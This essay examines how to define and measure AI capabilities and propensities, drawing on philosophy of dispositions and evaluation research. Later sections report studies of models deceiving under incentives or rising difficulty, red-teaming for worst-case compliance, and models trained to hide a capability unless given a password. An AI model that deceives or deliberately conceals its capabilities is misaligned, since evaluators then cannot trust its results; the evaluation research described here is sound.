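A cyclist with a broken leg can't ride today, and neither can a cyclist whose bicycle is at the repair shop. The cyclist without a bicycle clearly lacks the opportunity to ride, but Jaster finds it unclear whether the one with the broken leg does too. She agrees with Kenny that opportunities are external and thinks that what counts as external depends on context.

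In 2013, Kadri Vihvelin drew a related distinction between narrow abilities, which depend only on a person's internal constitution, and wide abilities, which also depend on the person's surroundings. This doesn't quite match the distinction between general and specific ability. A cyclist with a broken leg lacks the narrow ability to ride for now, but she may keep the general ability because she has the narrow one at most other times.

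Fixed weights don't change between runs the way a person's body changes when they break a leg. Any difference between runs lies outside the weights, so if we count the weights as the model, the line between internal and external is in one way clearer for a model than for a person.

Philosophers also disagree about how many facts of the situation to hold fixed. In a 1964 passage that Jaster quotes, Tony Honoré described a strict use of "can" on which someone who tried and failed to do something could not do it. In this sense, Austin's golfer couldn't hole the putt he missed, and a model that gets a sum wrong couldn't do that sum. Jaster observes that people usually don't hold motivation fixed. They say that a vegetarian could have eaten the meat but wasn't motivated to.

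### What a missing resource takes away

To find out whether a missing resource deprives a model of an ability or only of an opportunity, a tester can supply the resource, leave the weights unchanged, and see whether the model then does the task. If it does, only the opportunity was missing. The tester also has to check that the resource isn't doing the task for the model.

**Internet access.** A model without an internet connection can't find today's exchange rate between the euro and the yen. If the same weights, once connected, search for the rate and report it correctly, the model had the general ability before it was connected. A connected model that makes useless searches lacks the ability, like someone holding a racquet who has never learned to play. Whether a connection counts as an opportunity also depends on how the claim describes the task. It does if the task is to find a published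 figure, but if the task is to prove a theorem, the model may find somebody else's proof, and copying it would show only that the model can search.

**Code execution.** A model can write a sorting program without an interpreter, so removing the interpreter takes away neither that ability nor the opportunity to use it. Running the program does require an interpreter, so a model without one is like a pianist without a piano, who has the general ability to play but lacks the opportunity. If the claim is about doing sums unaided, access to an interpreter doesn't count as an opportunity, just as access to a calculator wouldn't.

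**Time and computing budget.** A pianist with five minutes to spare can't play a twenty-minute sonata, but she lacks only the opportunity. The same is true of a model that needs 5,000 tokens of working when the service stops it at 1,000. Some abilities have a time limit built in. Honoré gives the example of a typist who claims she can type sixty words a minute. Typing sixty words in an hour would not support her claim, since nearly anyone can do that. "Can spot a fraudulent payment before it clears" also includes a time limit. Kittle adds that someone who needs two or three tries to change a tyre can still reliably change it, though without much skill. With no limit on tries, even UNIFORM would eventually output the right sum, so a claim about a model has to include some budget.

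**Permission to act.** A developer who withholds the password to an email account removes the model's opportunity to send email. If she instead connects the account and writes "do not send email" in the prompt, the model still has that opportunity, like the vegetarian with meat in front of her, and a safety report shouldn't describe it as unable to send email.

Some acts also require authority. Jaster points out that the ability to baptise depends partly on social practices, even though it is a general ability. Similarly, a model that outputs "your refund is approved" approves a refund only if the company has authorised it to. If the company withdraws that authority, the model loses the ability to grant refunds but keeps the ability to judge which customers qualify.

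**Context length** is the hardest of the five to classify. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once, and Harding and Sharadin note that developers train most language models with a fixed window. The company that runs the model may set a lower limit. Suppose a model has a window of 200,000 tokens, but the cheap version of the service accepts only 32,000. When a user submits a novel of 150,000 tokens, the service cuts off most of it. The model has lost an opportunity, since the company could raise the limit without changing the model's weights. The user gets fewer than 32,000 tokens, because the developer's hidden instructions and any tool documentation take up part of the same window.

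A chronicle of 400,000 tokens exceeds the model's official context window, which suggests that the model lacks the ability to take it in at once, but the official figure may be wrong. Suppose an engineer gets the software to accept the whole chronicle without changing the model's weights. If the model's summary ignores the second half, the model had the opportunity and failed, which is evidence that it lacks the ability. If the summary is good, the earlier limit came from the software.

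Even a model that can't take in the whole chronicle may be able to summarise it. A scaffold could give it one chapter at a time and store its summaries, much as people read books too long to hold in mind all at once. As long as the model writes and combines the summaries itself, the scaffold gives it an opportunity to use an ability it already has.

### From the model to the product and back

Claims about a model are usually about its general ability, while claims about a product are usually about what the model can do in one set of surroundings. Harding and Sharadin consider a product with a perfect content filter, which stops every output of some harmful kind from reaching the user. They conclude that the filter masks the model's general ability, and that the model lacks the ability when deployed with the filter. Whittle, discussing the uranium pile and its boron rods, thinks it matters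 little whether people say that the object lacks an ability in those surroundings or that the whole system lacks it. Here the whole system is the product.

The filter is a counterexample to the inference from "the model can do X" to "this product can do X". It is therefore also a counterexample to the logically equivalent inference from "this product cannot do X" to "the model cannot do X". In practice, a customer who reasons from the model to the product may pay for something she never gets, while a safety official who reasons from the product to the model may approve the release of weights that anyone could then run without the filter.

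The inference can also fail without a filter. Harding and Sharadin mention customer-service systems in which users choose from a fixed menu of questions. The model in such a system may be able to translate Finnish, but users can't ask it to because that request isn't on the menu.

Kittle argues that a person with a broad ability must also have some narrower ability, because she succeeds in some circumstances, but she need not have any particular one. In Whittle's example, Sally can sing but freezes in front of her aunt. Similarly, if a model can do X, it does X under some arrangement of prompt, tools and filters, but a particular product may not have that arrangement.

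Success in a product doesn't establish a general ability in the model either. Suppose the model in a revision app has memorised the answers to the app's 500 chemistry questions. It gets 98% right in the app but 22% right on new questions of the same difficulty. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the model has a specific ability in that app but lacks the general ability. They compare it to their vase expert Kevin working for an auctioneer who receives only vases that Kevin has seen before. On Kittle's account, the model has a narrow general ability to answer those 500 questions, and the app provides the opportunity.

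Both descriptions predict that the app will work while the question bank stays the same. If the publisher adds 100 new questions and users get all 600 equally often, the expected score falls only to about 85%. A manager who looks at the overall score may not notice that the model fails on nearly four in five of the new questions.

### Whether the line is only a convention

It seems obvious that the piano is outside the pianist because she has a body, but a model has no body or setting of its own. Its weights are just a file of numbers without a tokenizer, an inference procedure and a computer to run them, and no particular choice of these is more natural than the others. A critic could conclude that whether a model without a tool lacks an ability or an opportunity is only a matter of convention.

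Harding and Sharadin largely agree about the boundary of a model, but they still offer a rule for drawing it. Under this rule, a feature belongs to the model to the extent that it stays fixed across all evaluations. This excludes the tokenizer, because researchers sometimes change it.

The boundary is partly conventional for people too, as the cyclist's broken leg shows. Once someone has drawn it, the remaining questions are factual. For example, if we define the model as the weights, whether it finds the exchange rate when someone connects it to the internet is a question of fact.

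A convention can also be better or worse for a purpose. An official deciding whether a developer may release a model's weights should draw the boundary around the weights, because anyone who downloads them can add tools, raise the limit on input length and leave out the filter. A customer should draw it around the product, because she can change only the prompt. If the official drew the boundary around the product, she would predict that the released model would produce nothing harmful, and could be badly wrong.

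Harding and Sharadin's rule could lead to the same mistake. If every evaluator tested a model through the same filtered website, the filter would stay fixed across evaluations, so the rule would count it as part of the model. For decisions about misuse, it would be safer to count as part of the model only what a misuser couldn't easily change. Their account allows this amendment, since they hold that the right boundary is the one most useful for the aims of evaluation.

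## Probability and proportion in accounts of capability

A model that samples its outputs may get a sum right on one run and wrong on the next, even when the weights, prompt and tools are fixed. In the earlier temperature example, the model outputs 57 for 23 + 34 on about 84% of runs. On the simple conditional analysis, it is capable of doing the sum only if it would output 57 if someone asked. On the usual theory of such conditionals, this is true only if it outputs 57 in all the closest possibilities in which someone asks, meaning those most like the actual situation. In some of them it samples a different output, so the conditional is false. The conditional is also false for a model that gets the sum right on 1% of runs, so the analysis cannot rank the two models.

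### Dispositions that might not show themselves

In *Minkish dispositions*, Hájek calls a disposition "minkish" if a thing has it but might not display it when the stimulus occurs, and he argues that such dispositions are almost everywhere. One wine glass may have a 90% chance of breaking when someone strikes it. Another may have a strong spot, perhaps a tenth of its surface, where it would survive a blow. Both glasses are fragile, but it is false to say of either that it would break if struck, because it might not. A model that samples its outputs is like the first glass. Greedy decoding removes the chance, but the model can still be asked for a sum in countless wordings and may fail on a few of them, which makes it like the second glass.

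Some philosophers would reply that there is a fact about what a glass with a 90% chance of breaking if struck would do, even if nobody can know it. Hájek answers by supposing that someone strikes the glass and it survives by luck. It is then plainly false that the glass would break if struck, yet it was fragile, which is why its survival was lucky. The case also counts against Lewis's reformed analysis, which requires the blow and the causal basis of the fragility to together cause the glass to break, because here the glass doesn't break.

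Adding "probably" to the conditional doesn't fix it. The glass might be struck on its strong spot, where its chance of breaking would be close to zero, so it is false that a blow would give it a high chance of breaking. The requirement can also be too strong. Hájek thinks we might say that rattlesnakes, unlike more docile snakes, are disposed to attack when provoked, even if they attack less than half the time.

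### A suitable proportion of cases

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, replace the single conditional with a large number of very specific ones:

A thing is disposed to M when C if and only if, in a suitable proportion of C-cases, it would M.

A C-case is one specific way for the stimulus to occur, such as a drop from one metre onto a surface of a given hardness. For the adding model, a C-case would specify the numbers, the wording, the sampling temperature and everything else that affects the output.

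This account allows dispositions to come in degrees and be compared. One glass is more fragile than another if it would break in a larger share of the cases. The context determines how large a share is enough for a glass to count as fragile, and it need not be a majority. In Manley and Wasserman's example, Fred counts as disposed to become violent in the evening although he does so on only about a third of evenings.

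Finks and masks pose little problem for proportional accounts of dispositions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A glass in packing material would still break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which someone strikes it, since most of those cases contain no packing. Similarly, a steel bar next to a device that would shatter it stays whole in most cases. An output filter on one website would affect only the cases that include that website. But a tendency to refuse that is trained into a model's weights is present in every case, so it lowers the proportion of cases in which the model succeeds, just as a lack of skill would.

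Chance also causes a problem for accounts based on proportion. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, imagines an object with a 99% chance of breaking in each dropping-case. If a case leaves the outcome to chance, it is arguably never true that the object *would* break, so the proportion is zero and the object isn't fragile. Vetter proposes making each case a complete possible history, including how the chance event turns out, so that the object breaks in about 99% of cases. Manley and Wasserman suggest asking instead in how many cases the object would *probably* break. Vetter objects that this requires two thresholds, one for the share of cases and one for the chance within each case, when one would do.

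She also asks what the proportion is supposed to be suitable *for*. A typical fragile glass might break in at least 70% of the cases in which someone drops it. But Manley and Wasserman also allow dispositions with no particular stimulus, and suspect that fragility is one of them. The relevant cases then include those in which the glass stands safely in a cupboard, and the glass might break in less than 1% of all the relevant cases. If a suitable proportion can be almost anything between none and all, we learn very little from the phrase "suitable proportion".

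### Dropping the stimulus

The remedy in *Dispositions without Conditionals* (Vetter, 2014) is to drop the stimulus from every disposition. A disposition is then simply a disposition to M, and is most closely related to possibility. To be fragile, for example, is to be able to break easily. In support, Vetter points out that dictionaries define "fragile" and "soluble" with phrases like "easily destroyed" and "capable of being dissolved", without mentioning a conditional.

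"Easily" has degrees, which Vetter again measures by the share of cases. A fragile thing needs to break in only a few cases, though in more than a sturdy thing does. For "breakable", one case is enough, so a steel bridge is breakable without being fragile. She deals with finks and masks by holding the thing's internal make-up fixed and varying everything outside it as widely as possible. A packed vase and an identical unpacked one then get the same score. She leaves open whether this defines dispositions or only gives a useful model of them.

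This version fits AI capabilities less well. In most possible situations nobody asks a model for a sum, so even a perfect adder gives correct sums in only a tiny share of them. This needn't affect comparisons, because requests for sums make up the same share of situations for every model. But a model that also adds unprompted in conversations about gardening would count as more disposed to add than an equally accurate model that adds only when asked. That may be a reasonable measure of propensity, but most people would say the two models are equally able to add.

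### Which cases count

The main objection to both accounts is that nothing determines how to count the cases. There are infinitely many ways to drop a glass, and the set of drops that break it may be mathematically the same size as the set of all drops. Manley and Wasserman point out that infinite sets sometimes still have a natural measure of size. For example, the stretch of a line from 2 to 100 metres is longer than the stretch from 1 to 2 metres, though both contain equally many points. Manley and Wasserman are unsure whether possible cases have such a measure.

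Vetter would avoid dealing with infinitely many cases by using a finite sample that is as varied as possible. She compares Ann, who loses her temper whenever someone shouts at her but never otherwise, with Betty, who sometimes loses it when people shout, stare, ask her to wait or fail to bring the dessert she wanted. Even if the two get angry equally often, Vetter counts Betty as more irascible, partly because it is harder to avoid provoking her.

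By the same reasoning, a model that succeeds erratically with many kinds of prompt would rank above one that succeeds every time with a single template. This seems right for a harmful capability, since one template is easier to block than dozens. But a company that can make its staff use the template would reasonably prefer the model that always succeeds with it.

For language models, the Main difficulty is how to weight the possible cases, not that there are infinitely many. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a finite number of possible ten-token prompts, about 10⁴⁷, but nearly all of them are gibberish. A count that weighted them equally would measure how the model responds to gibberish. An evaluator therefore has to choose a weighting, and the choice can change the result completely.

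Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 prompts and succeeds on 8 of the other 10. All of the following scores are correct:

| How the evaluator counts | Score |
|---|---|
| Every prompt equally | 8% |
| Only the prompts that the model attempts | 80% |
| By customer use, if the ten attempted prompts make up 60% of requests | 48% |
| Each kind of request once, if the 90 refused prompts are rewordings of one request | 73% |

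If "can" requires success in at least half the cases, the model has the capability under two of these counts and lacks it under the other two. More testing wouldn't settle the matter. Harding and Sharadin have a reason to choose 80%, since refusals aren't attempts, but that reason comes from their condition about trying rather than from the idea of a suitable proportion.

*A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (Gebharter and Fischer, 2019) avoids averaging over circumstances. It treats a disposition as a cause-and-effect structure in which bringing about the stimulus makes the manifestation more probable in certain circumstances. This excludes UNIFORM, the model that picks every token at random, because asking it for 23 + 34 doesn't make 57 any more likely. But any increase counts, however small. If asking a model for a proof raised its chance of outputting a correct one from one in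 a billion to one in a million, the model would have the disposition, but a user still couldn't rely on it to produce the proof.

### Success in k attempts

Software engineers and AI researchers often let a model try a task several times. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer has probability p of being right, it has probability 1 − p of being wrong. When the samples are independent, the probability that all k are wrong is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so

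pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem on 2% of its attempts has a pass@100 (the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds) of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Whether an evaluator concludes that the model can solve the problem will therefore probably depend on whether they give it one attempt or a hundred. The formula assumes that each attempt starts afresh from the same prompt. Under greedy decoding, all hundred answers would normally be identical, so the extra attempts would add nothing.

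Repeated attempts can also distinguish models with the same average score. Suppose model A always solves half of the tasks in a test and never solves the others, while model B solves every task half the time. Both score 50% on single attempts. With ten attempts per task, A still solves 50% of the tasks, but B solves 1 − 0.5¹⁰ of them, or 99.9%. If users need ten correct answers in a row to the same task, A does better, because it succeeds on half of the tasks while B has about one chance in a thousand on each.

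To get these results, an evaluator has to compute pass@k for each task and then average, because putting the overall 50% into the formula would wrongly give A 99.9% as well. A and B both succeed in half of the cases if every run counts as a separate case, but A solves half of the tasks at least 90% of the time and B solves none of them that often. This difference is a reason to keep the two thresholds that Vetter wanted to reduce to one.

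### Random answers and a checker

For any p above zero, pass@k approaches 100% as k grows. With no limit on attempts, UNIFORM therefore has every capability whose successful outputs it can produce at all. Its chance of getting 23 + 34 right is one in 50,000 per attempt, so it has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 35,000 attempts. For one particular proof of only 20 tokens, it would need about 10⁹⁴ attempts. A realistic limit on attempts rules out the proof but can still allow the sum, so the limit alone doesn't explain why UNIFORM can't add.

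UNIFORM would succeed mostly because someone else picked out the 57. A pass@k score counts a task as solved if at least one of the k samples is right, but a user needs to know which one. In the 2% example, a hundred attempts contain two right answers on average. A user who picks one attempt at random is right 2% of the time, the same as if the model had answered once.

A perfect checker raises this to the full 87%. Some tasks have a nearly perfect checker, such as a program that verifies formal proofs. An imperfect checker may help much less. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. It then accepts about two right answers and five wrong ones, and a user who picks one of these at random is right only about 29% of the time.

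Whether pass@k measures what the model itself can do depends on where the checker comes from. The improvement belongs to the model if it checks its own answers, but if a separate program checks them, the 87% is the success rate of the model and the program together. UNIFORM with a perfect checker is a very slow search, and all the knowledge of arithmetic is in the checker. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts at a hard problem differs because it makes the search short enough to be practical.

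The user must also be able to tolerate wrong attempts. A programmer can discard 98 programs that fail their tests, but a company can't send 98 wrong payments to make two correct ones. Someone misusing a model may need only one success and may find out at once whether an attempt has worked, so a high k is often relevant for dangerous capabilities. Researchers also use pass@k to study whether further training gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing ones more reliable.

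### How a reliability threshold changes a published figure

One of the best-known measures of AI progress, the "time horizon", uses such a threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a time horizon for each leading model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour time horizon therefore refers to how long the tasks take humans, not how long the model works.

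METR first had people with relevant expertise do the tasks and timed them. The original tasks all involved software engineering or research, and took people between one second and 16 hours. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model then attempted each task about eight times, and METR fitted a logistic curve to predict success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

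P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and b says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on the original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Raising the success threshold by 30 percentage points reduced the time horizon by a factor of almost 11. The 50% figure was a record at the time, while the 80% figure was about the same as for older models, so whether the model looked like a large advance depended on the threshold.

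If both figures lie on one curve of this form, b is about 0.58, and extrapolating the curve gives a 95% time horizon of roughly two minutes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that there are no data for 95% or 99% success, and that a graph with a 50% threshold doesn't address reliability at all. His complaint is fair if people read the time horizon as the length of task they can safely hand over. A 50% threshold is easier to defend for comparing models, because a test of limited size can locate the middle of the curve more precisely than its ends.

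The time horizon also can't distinguish model A from model B. A 50% success rate on five-hour tasks may mean that a model reliably solves half of them, like model A, or that it solves each of them half the time, like model B. A user could overcome model B's unreliability by running it again and checking the results, but more attempts wouldn't help with the tasks that model A never solves.

METR (2026) has since moved to a new set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models on it. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error. Newer models soon came close to the limit of what these tasks can measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so the remaining tasks gave little evidence of where it would fail. Marcus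 gives about 16 hours for its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats measurements above that length as unreliable. Marcus points out that the same tasks would still leave plenty of room for improvement if METR required 80% success.

The choice of tasks matters as much as the threshold. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of ways its tasks differ from real work. For example, a program can score all of them automatically, and very few penalize mistakes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the graph with OpenAI's data on its own research work. He finds that the 80% time horizon on that work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's graph predicted. If he is right, METR's measurements may still be accurate for METR's tasks. The mistake would be applying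 the proportion of successes on those tasks to work where the goals are less clear and no program can tell whether the work is finished.

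## Experiments that vary task demands and incentives

When an account bases a capability on the proportion of cases in which a system succeeds, the evaluator must decide how much each case counts. Voudouris and colleagues avoid that decision by reporting how the chance of success changes from one kind of case to another. Similarly, testers measure how fragile a glass is by finding the force at which it breaks, rather than by averaging over many different blows.

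The approach rests on three commitments from the philosophical literature. A disposition has a causal basis, it comes in degrees, and it allows comparison, so one system can have more mathematical capability than another even if nobody has tested them in identical situations. The quantity to measure is

p(v | π, θ),

the probability of a behaviour v in a situation π for a system θ. For the adding model, v is giving the right sum. π lists the features of the situation that the tester thinks affect v, such as the number of digits. θ stands for the properties of the system that interact with those features, which the tester infers from the results. The tester keeps the system fixed, varies π and records how often v occurs. For a capability the varied features are demands, which make the task harder or easier, and for a propensity they are incentives.

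Read literally, this excludes a perfect adder, because its success rate never varies with the demands. Voudouris and colleagues would presumably also count a system whose success rate stays high as the demands rise.

The tester must also put the demands on a scale before running the test, without using the system's own failures. Many AI evaluations break this rule when they borrow item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form,

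P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is now the system's ability and b the difficulty of the item. Researchers often estimate both from one table of successes and failures. An item then counts as difficult because models failed it, which doesn't explain why they failed, and adding stronger models to the table can change everyone's estimates. METR's time horizon does better here, because METR timed people on the tasks, though human time mixes many demands into one scale.

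### Arithmetic and honesty

Voudouris and colleagues illustrate the method with proposed experiments on one capability and one propensity, but they ran no models and give no numbers. In the arithmetic example, the behaviour is a correct final answer to a problem with several steps. The tester varies the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the complexity of the carrying.

The resulting curve can show differences between models that an average hides. Suppose two models take a test with equal numbers of sums of each length from one to eight digits. One gets every sum right up to five digits and none beyond, while the other gets 62.5% right at every length. Both average 62.5%, but an accountant with four-digit sums could rely on the first model and not the second. If the test had stopped at four digits, the same two models would have averaged 100% and 62.5%.

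To test honesty, the tester varies how much moral justification the user gives for a request, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether there are signs of monitoring. But the design measures whether the model gives disallowed procedural advice, which is a poor measure of honesty because a model can give disallowed advice that is entirely true, or lie when it refuses.

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas such as whether to accept a manager's praise for a teammate's analysis, and varied the cost of honesty from $1,000 to $100,000. When the models had to answer at once, they gave the honest option the higher probability about 80% of the time, and its probability tended to fall as the cost rose. Voudouris and colleagues want testers to map relationships of this kind. No model stood to lose any money, so the experiment shows only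 which option a model picks when asked.

### Propensities with an ideal band

More of a capability normally helps a system, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. Suppose a model must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, at $15. A model with too strong a propensity to take risks chooses the 1% chance of $500, while one with too weak a propensity chooses the $10.

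In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore use a curve that rises and then falls:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

Here θ is the model's position on the propensity scale, l and u are the ends of the item's "ideal band", a sets how steep the curve's sides are, and A scales the peak to 1. For the three gambles, the band runs from −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With the adjustment for the band's width and a basic steepness of 1, a model at −1 chooses correctly every time, a model at 1 does so about 54% of the time, and a model at 3 about 4%. If u is infinite, the second half of the formula drops out, leaving the ordinary rising curve for a capability.

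They tested 12 models on risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism, which is answering beyond one's knowledge. The questions were easy, so that a lack of capability would not interfere. Instructions in the prompt pushed each model towards one of seven levels, and in most cases the correlation between the instructed and measured levels was at least 0.9. The questions come closer to varying incentives than the instructions do, since telling a model to prefer certainty does not give it an incentive. If a red pot holds $100 and a blue pot $101, a slight preference for red is enough to produce the wrong choice, but $200 in the blue pot would outweigh that preference.

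Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then trained a program to predict which questions each model would get right. One version used 18 ratings of what a question demands, such as logical reasoning. Another added a rating of how much the question tolerates ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge. They scored the predictions by how often the program gave a question the model got right a higher chance of success than one the model got wrong, so guessing scores 0.5.

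On 360 questions from TimeQA and MentalQA, they describe the usual gain from adding propensities as 0.02 or 0.03. Averaged over the 27 combinations of model and instruction they list, the gain from adding ultracrepidarianism alone is nearer 0.016, and predictions got worse in eight combinations. They also used six existing tests not designed around propensities. Adding propensity ratings gained 0.019 when the program predicted results on a test it had not trained on, and predictions improved for ten of 12 models. When it had trained on other questions from the same tests, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance. Propensities thus seem to improve prediction a little, mainly on unfamiliar tests.

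*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* extends the set to 28 propensities, including altruism, conformity and the need for power, with 8,376 items. It does not estimate any AI system's propensities. One OpenAI model wrote the items, each with an intended band, and another judged the bands without seeing the intended ones. The two bands matched exactly on 30.5% of the items and differed by at most one level at each end on 83.2%. Among the 14 propensities with the most items, 420 each, exact agreement ranged from 62% for cooperativeness to 6% for psychopathy. This agreement shows that the items are fairly consistent with the written definitions, but both models could make the same mistake, and there is no independent record of the right bands.

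### Benchmarks, red-teaming and the worst case

Voudouris and colleagues argue that neither benchmark averages nor red-teaming measures a disposition. A score of 62.5% on a mathematics test doesn't separate failures due to long calculations from failures due to abstraction. Scores also tend to combine the effects of the model with those of its hidden instructions, its filters and even the people involved. In an uplift study, for example, people attempt something dangerous with a model's help, and the result may depend more on their skill and motivation than on the model. Voudouris and colleagues cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, in which nearly half were meant to measure something whose definition was contested or missing, and fewer than one in six used any statistical test to support their comparisons.

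The criticism of benchmarks is mostly that they average results across items. Labeling each item with its number of digits and steps turns the same answers into a rough curve of performance against task demands. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did more or less this with existing tests.

Red-teaming is easier to defend, because a person who wants to misuse a model can choose the situation and will choose one in which the model helps. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in 999 situations out of 1,000 but complies 90% of the time in the remaining one. A curve of compliance against urgency, justification and monitoring might be close to zero everywhere, but the misuser would care only about the one situation in which the model usually complies. A red-teamer who finds that situation has shown that the model usually complies there, even without a theory of why.

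Voudouris and colleagues would answer that a curve shows how close a system is to the behaviour. If compliance rose from 1% to 8% as the justification grew stronger, a tester would have reason to worry about even stronger justifications, even if every red-teamer had failed. This is an advantage, but a curve covers only the features that someone thought to vary, and a successful attack may depend on a different one. An evaluator worried about misuse should probably search for the worst case first, then use curves to judge how reassuring a failed search is.

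### Whether demands and incentives vary independently

Separating capabilities from propensities is most useful when a tester can vary a task's demands and incentives independently. Prompts don't always allow this. For example, a long plea from a desperate user is an incentive, but it also gives the model more text to read.

Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) varied both task demands and incentives in *Artificial Effort*. They gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, and ran each task 20 times per model. Average accuracy ranged from 100% for adding three numbers to 25% for a small Sudoku. Promising the models money for correct answers had no detectable effect. This is some evidence for independence, but the test is weak because a verbal promise of money may not be an incentive for a model at all, and accuracy on addition had no room to improve. Belotti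 and colleagues also counted any answer longer than 2,048 tokens as wrong, so the Sudoku score may partly reflect that limit.

Other incentives have large effects on deception. *DecepEval* (2026) reports deception rates for nine models in tasks with tools, where the testers added one condition at a time. Every condition raised the rate. The prospect of a gain led to the most deception in eight of the nine models, while the threat of bad consequences led to the least in all seven models not from DeepSeek. Gains and threats therefore seem to work differently, and a single scale of "incentive strength" would hide that difference.

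Difficulty may also affect deception when the prompt offers no incentive. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models lists of who can contact whom and asked whether one person could reach another through a chain of contacts. They made the questions harder by adding people. One score was how often a model got a long question wrong but a shorter, related question right. The other was based on the difference between its accuracy when the chain was complete and its accuracy when a link was missing. Both scores rose with difficulty for most models, and Wu and colleagues take high values on both as strong evidence of deception.

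If Wu and colleagues are right, a change in demands can change a propensity. But a model that loses track of a long list and assumes the chain is complete would also score high on both, without hiding anything it had worked out. Wu and colleagues accept that the first score alone isn't enough to tell deception from a lack of capability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had a similar difficulty with Llama 3.2. It stayed on the cautious side even when they told it to answer beyond its knowledge, and they couldn't tell whether it was unable to follow the instruction or resistant to it.

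Thinking time further complicates the division between capabilities and propensities. Evaluators usually give a model room to reason because it helps with hard problems, but Yuan and colleagues found that reasoning before answering also made models more honest. Someone who gives a model more room to reason in order to measure a capability may therefore also change a propensity. Voudouris and colleagues allow for this by listing deliberation time among the features that might define further kinds of disposition.

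A tester can check whether demands and incentives act independently by testing every combination of the two and recording attempts separately from success. Suppose the invented adding model attempts all sums under neutral wording, and gets 96% of the short ones and 60% of the long ones right. If exam wording cut attempts to 40% at both lengths but didn't change the success rates on attempted sums, demands and incentives would have separate effects. If it cut attempts to 40% for short sums but 10% for long ones, the effect of the incentive would depend on the demand. The formula allows for this because π may include both factors. The tester would then have to report how the factors combine, since a separate curve for each would be misleading.

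### From harmless to dangerous tasks

Voudouris and colleagues propose predicting how AI systems would perform on tasks too dangerous to run by extrapolating from harmless ones, as engineers do with the strength of a material. But engineers can usually rely on earlier tests that pulled samples of the material until they broke. Evaluators have few comparable results for AI systems, and Voudouris and colleagues report no test of their method.

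Even on one clean scale, curves that fit the same data can diverge quickly outside its range. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of harmless tasks with five steps and 82% of those with ten. If it has a constant 2% chance of error at each step, it will succeed on about 36% of tasks with 50 steps. A standard logistic curve through the same two points predicts about 2%. The harmless data at five and ten steps fit both curves equally well, but a safety official would treat the two forecasts very differently.

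The dangerous task may also require things that the harmless ones don't. A harmless chemical synthesis and a dangerous one could have the same number of steps, but the dangerous one might depend on facts that the developer removed from the training data. The curve from the harmless tasks would then overestimate the danger. Evaluators can test part of the method by using performance on easy harmless tasks to predict performance on hard ones, or performance in one harmless field to predict performance in another. If those predictions fail, evaluators have little reason to trust predictions about dangerous tasks.

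Extrapolating a propensity seems even harder. Developers train models to treat dangerous requests differently from harmless ones, so a model's willingness to help with a recipe is a poor guide to whether it would help make a poison.

### Curves and verdicts

Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis gives a verdict based on attempts under the best background conditions, while Voudouris and colleagues give a curve. The two approaches often agree. Both treat the refusals in the exam as irrelevant to whether the model can add. An evaluator can also derive a verdict from a curve by choosing a prompt, a range of difficulty and a success rate that counts as reliable.

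The conditional analysis and the account from Voudouris and colleagues give different results when success depends on an unusual prompt. Suppose a model gets 95% of six-digit sums right with one prompt out of forty and 10% with each of the others. On the conditional analysis, it can add six-digit numbers. A curve that averages over the prompts shows about 12% accuracy at that length. Voudouris and colleagues could include the prompt as another feature to vary, which would reveal the 95%, but they would still not treat performance on the best prompt as the whole disposition.

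A yes-or-no verdict and a curve also differ near a threshold. If "reliably" means 90% and success falls from 91% at five digits to 89% at six, the verdict changes from "can" to "cannot", while the curve shows only a small drop. But an official who must permit or forbid a release needs a yes or a no, and to get one from a curve, somebody must first decide which level of difficulty matters and what rate of success is too high.

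## Experiments on models with deliberately hidden capabilities

When a model scores low, an evaluator usually can't tell whether the test missed a capability or the model lacks it. Some researchers avoid this problem by hiding a capability themselves. They train a model to do a task well when the prompt contains a password and badly when it doesn't. They can use the password to confirm that the capability is there, then test the model without it to see which tests find the capability. Such a model comes close to having a deliberately made mask, and the mask is intrinsic because the mechanism that hides the capability is in the model's weights.

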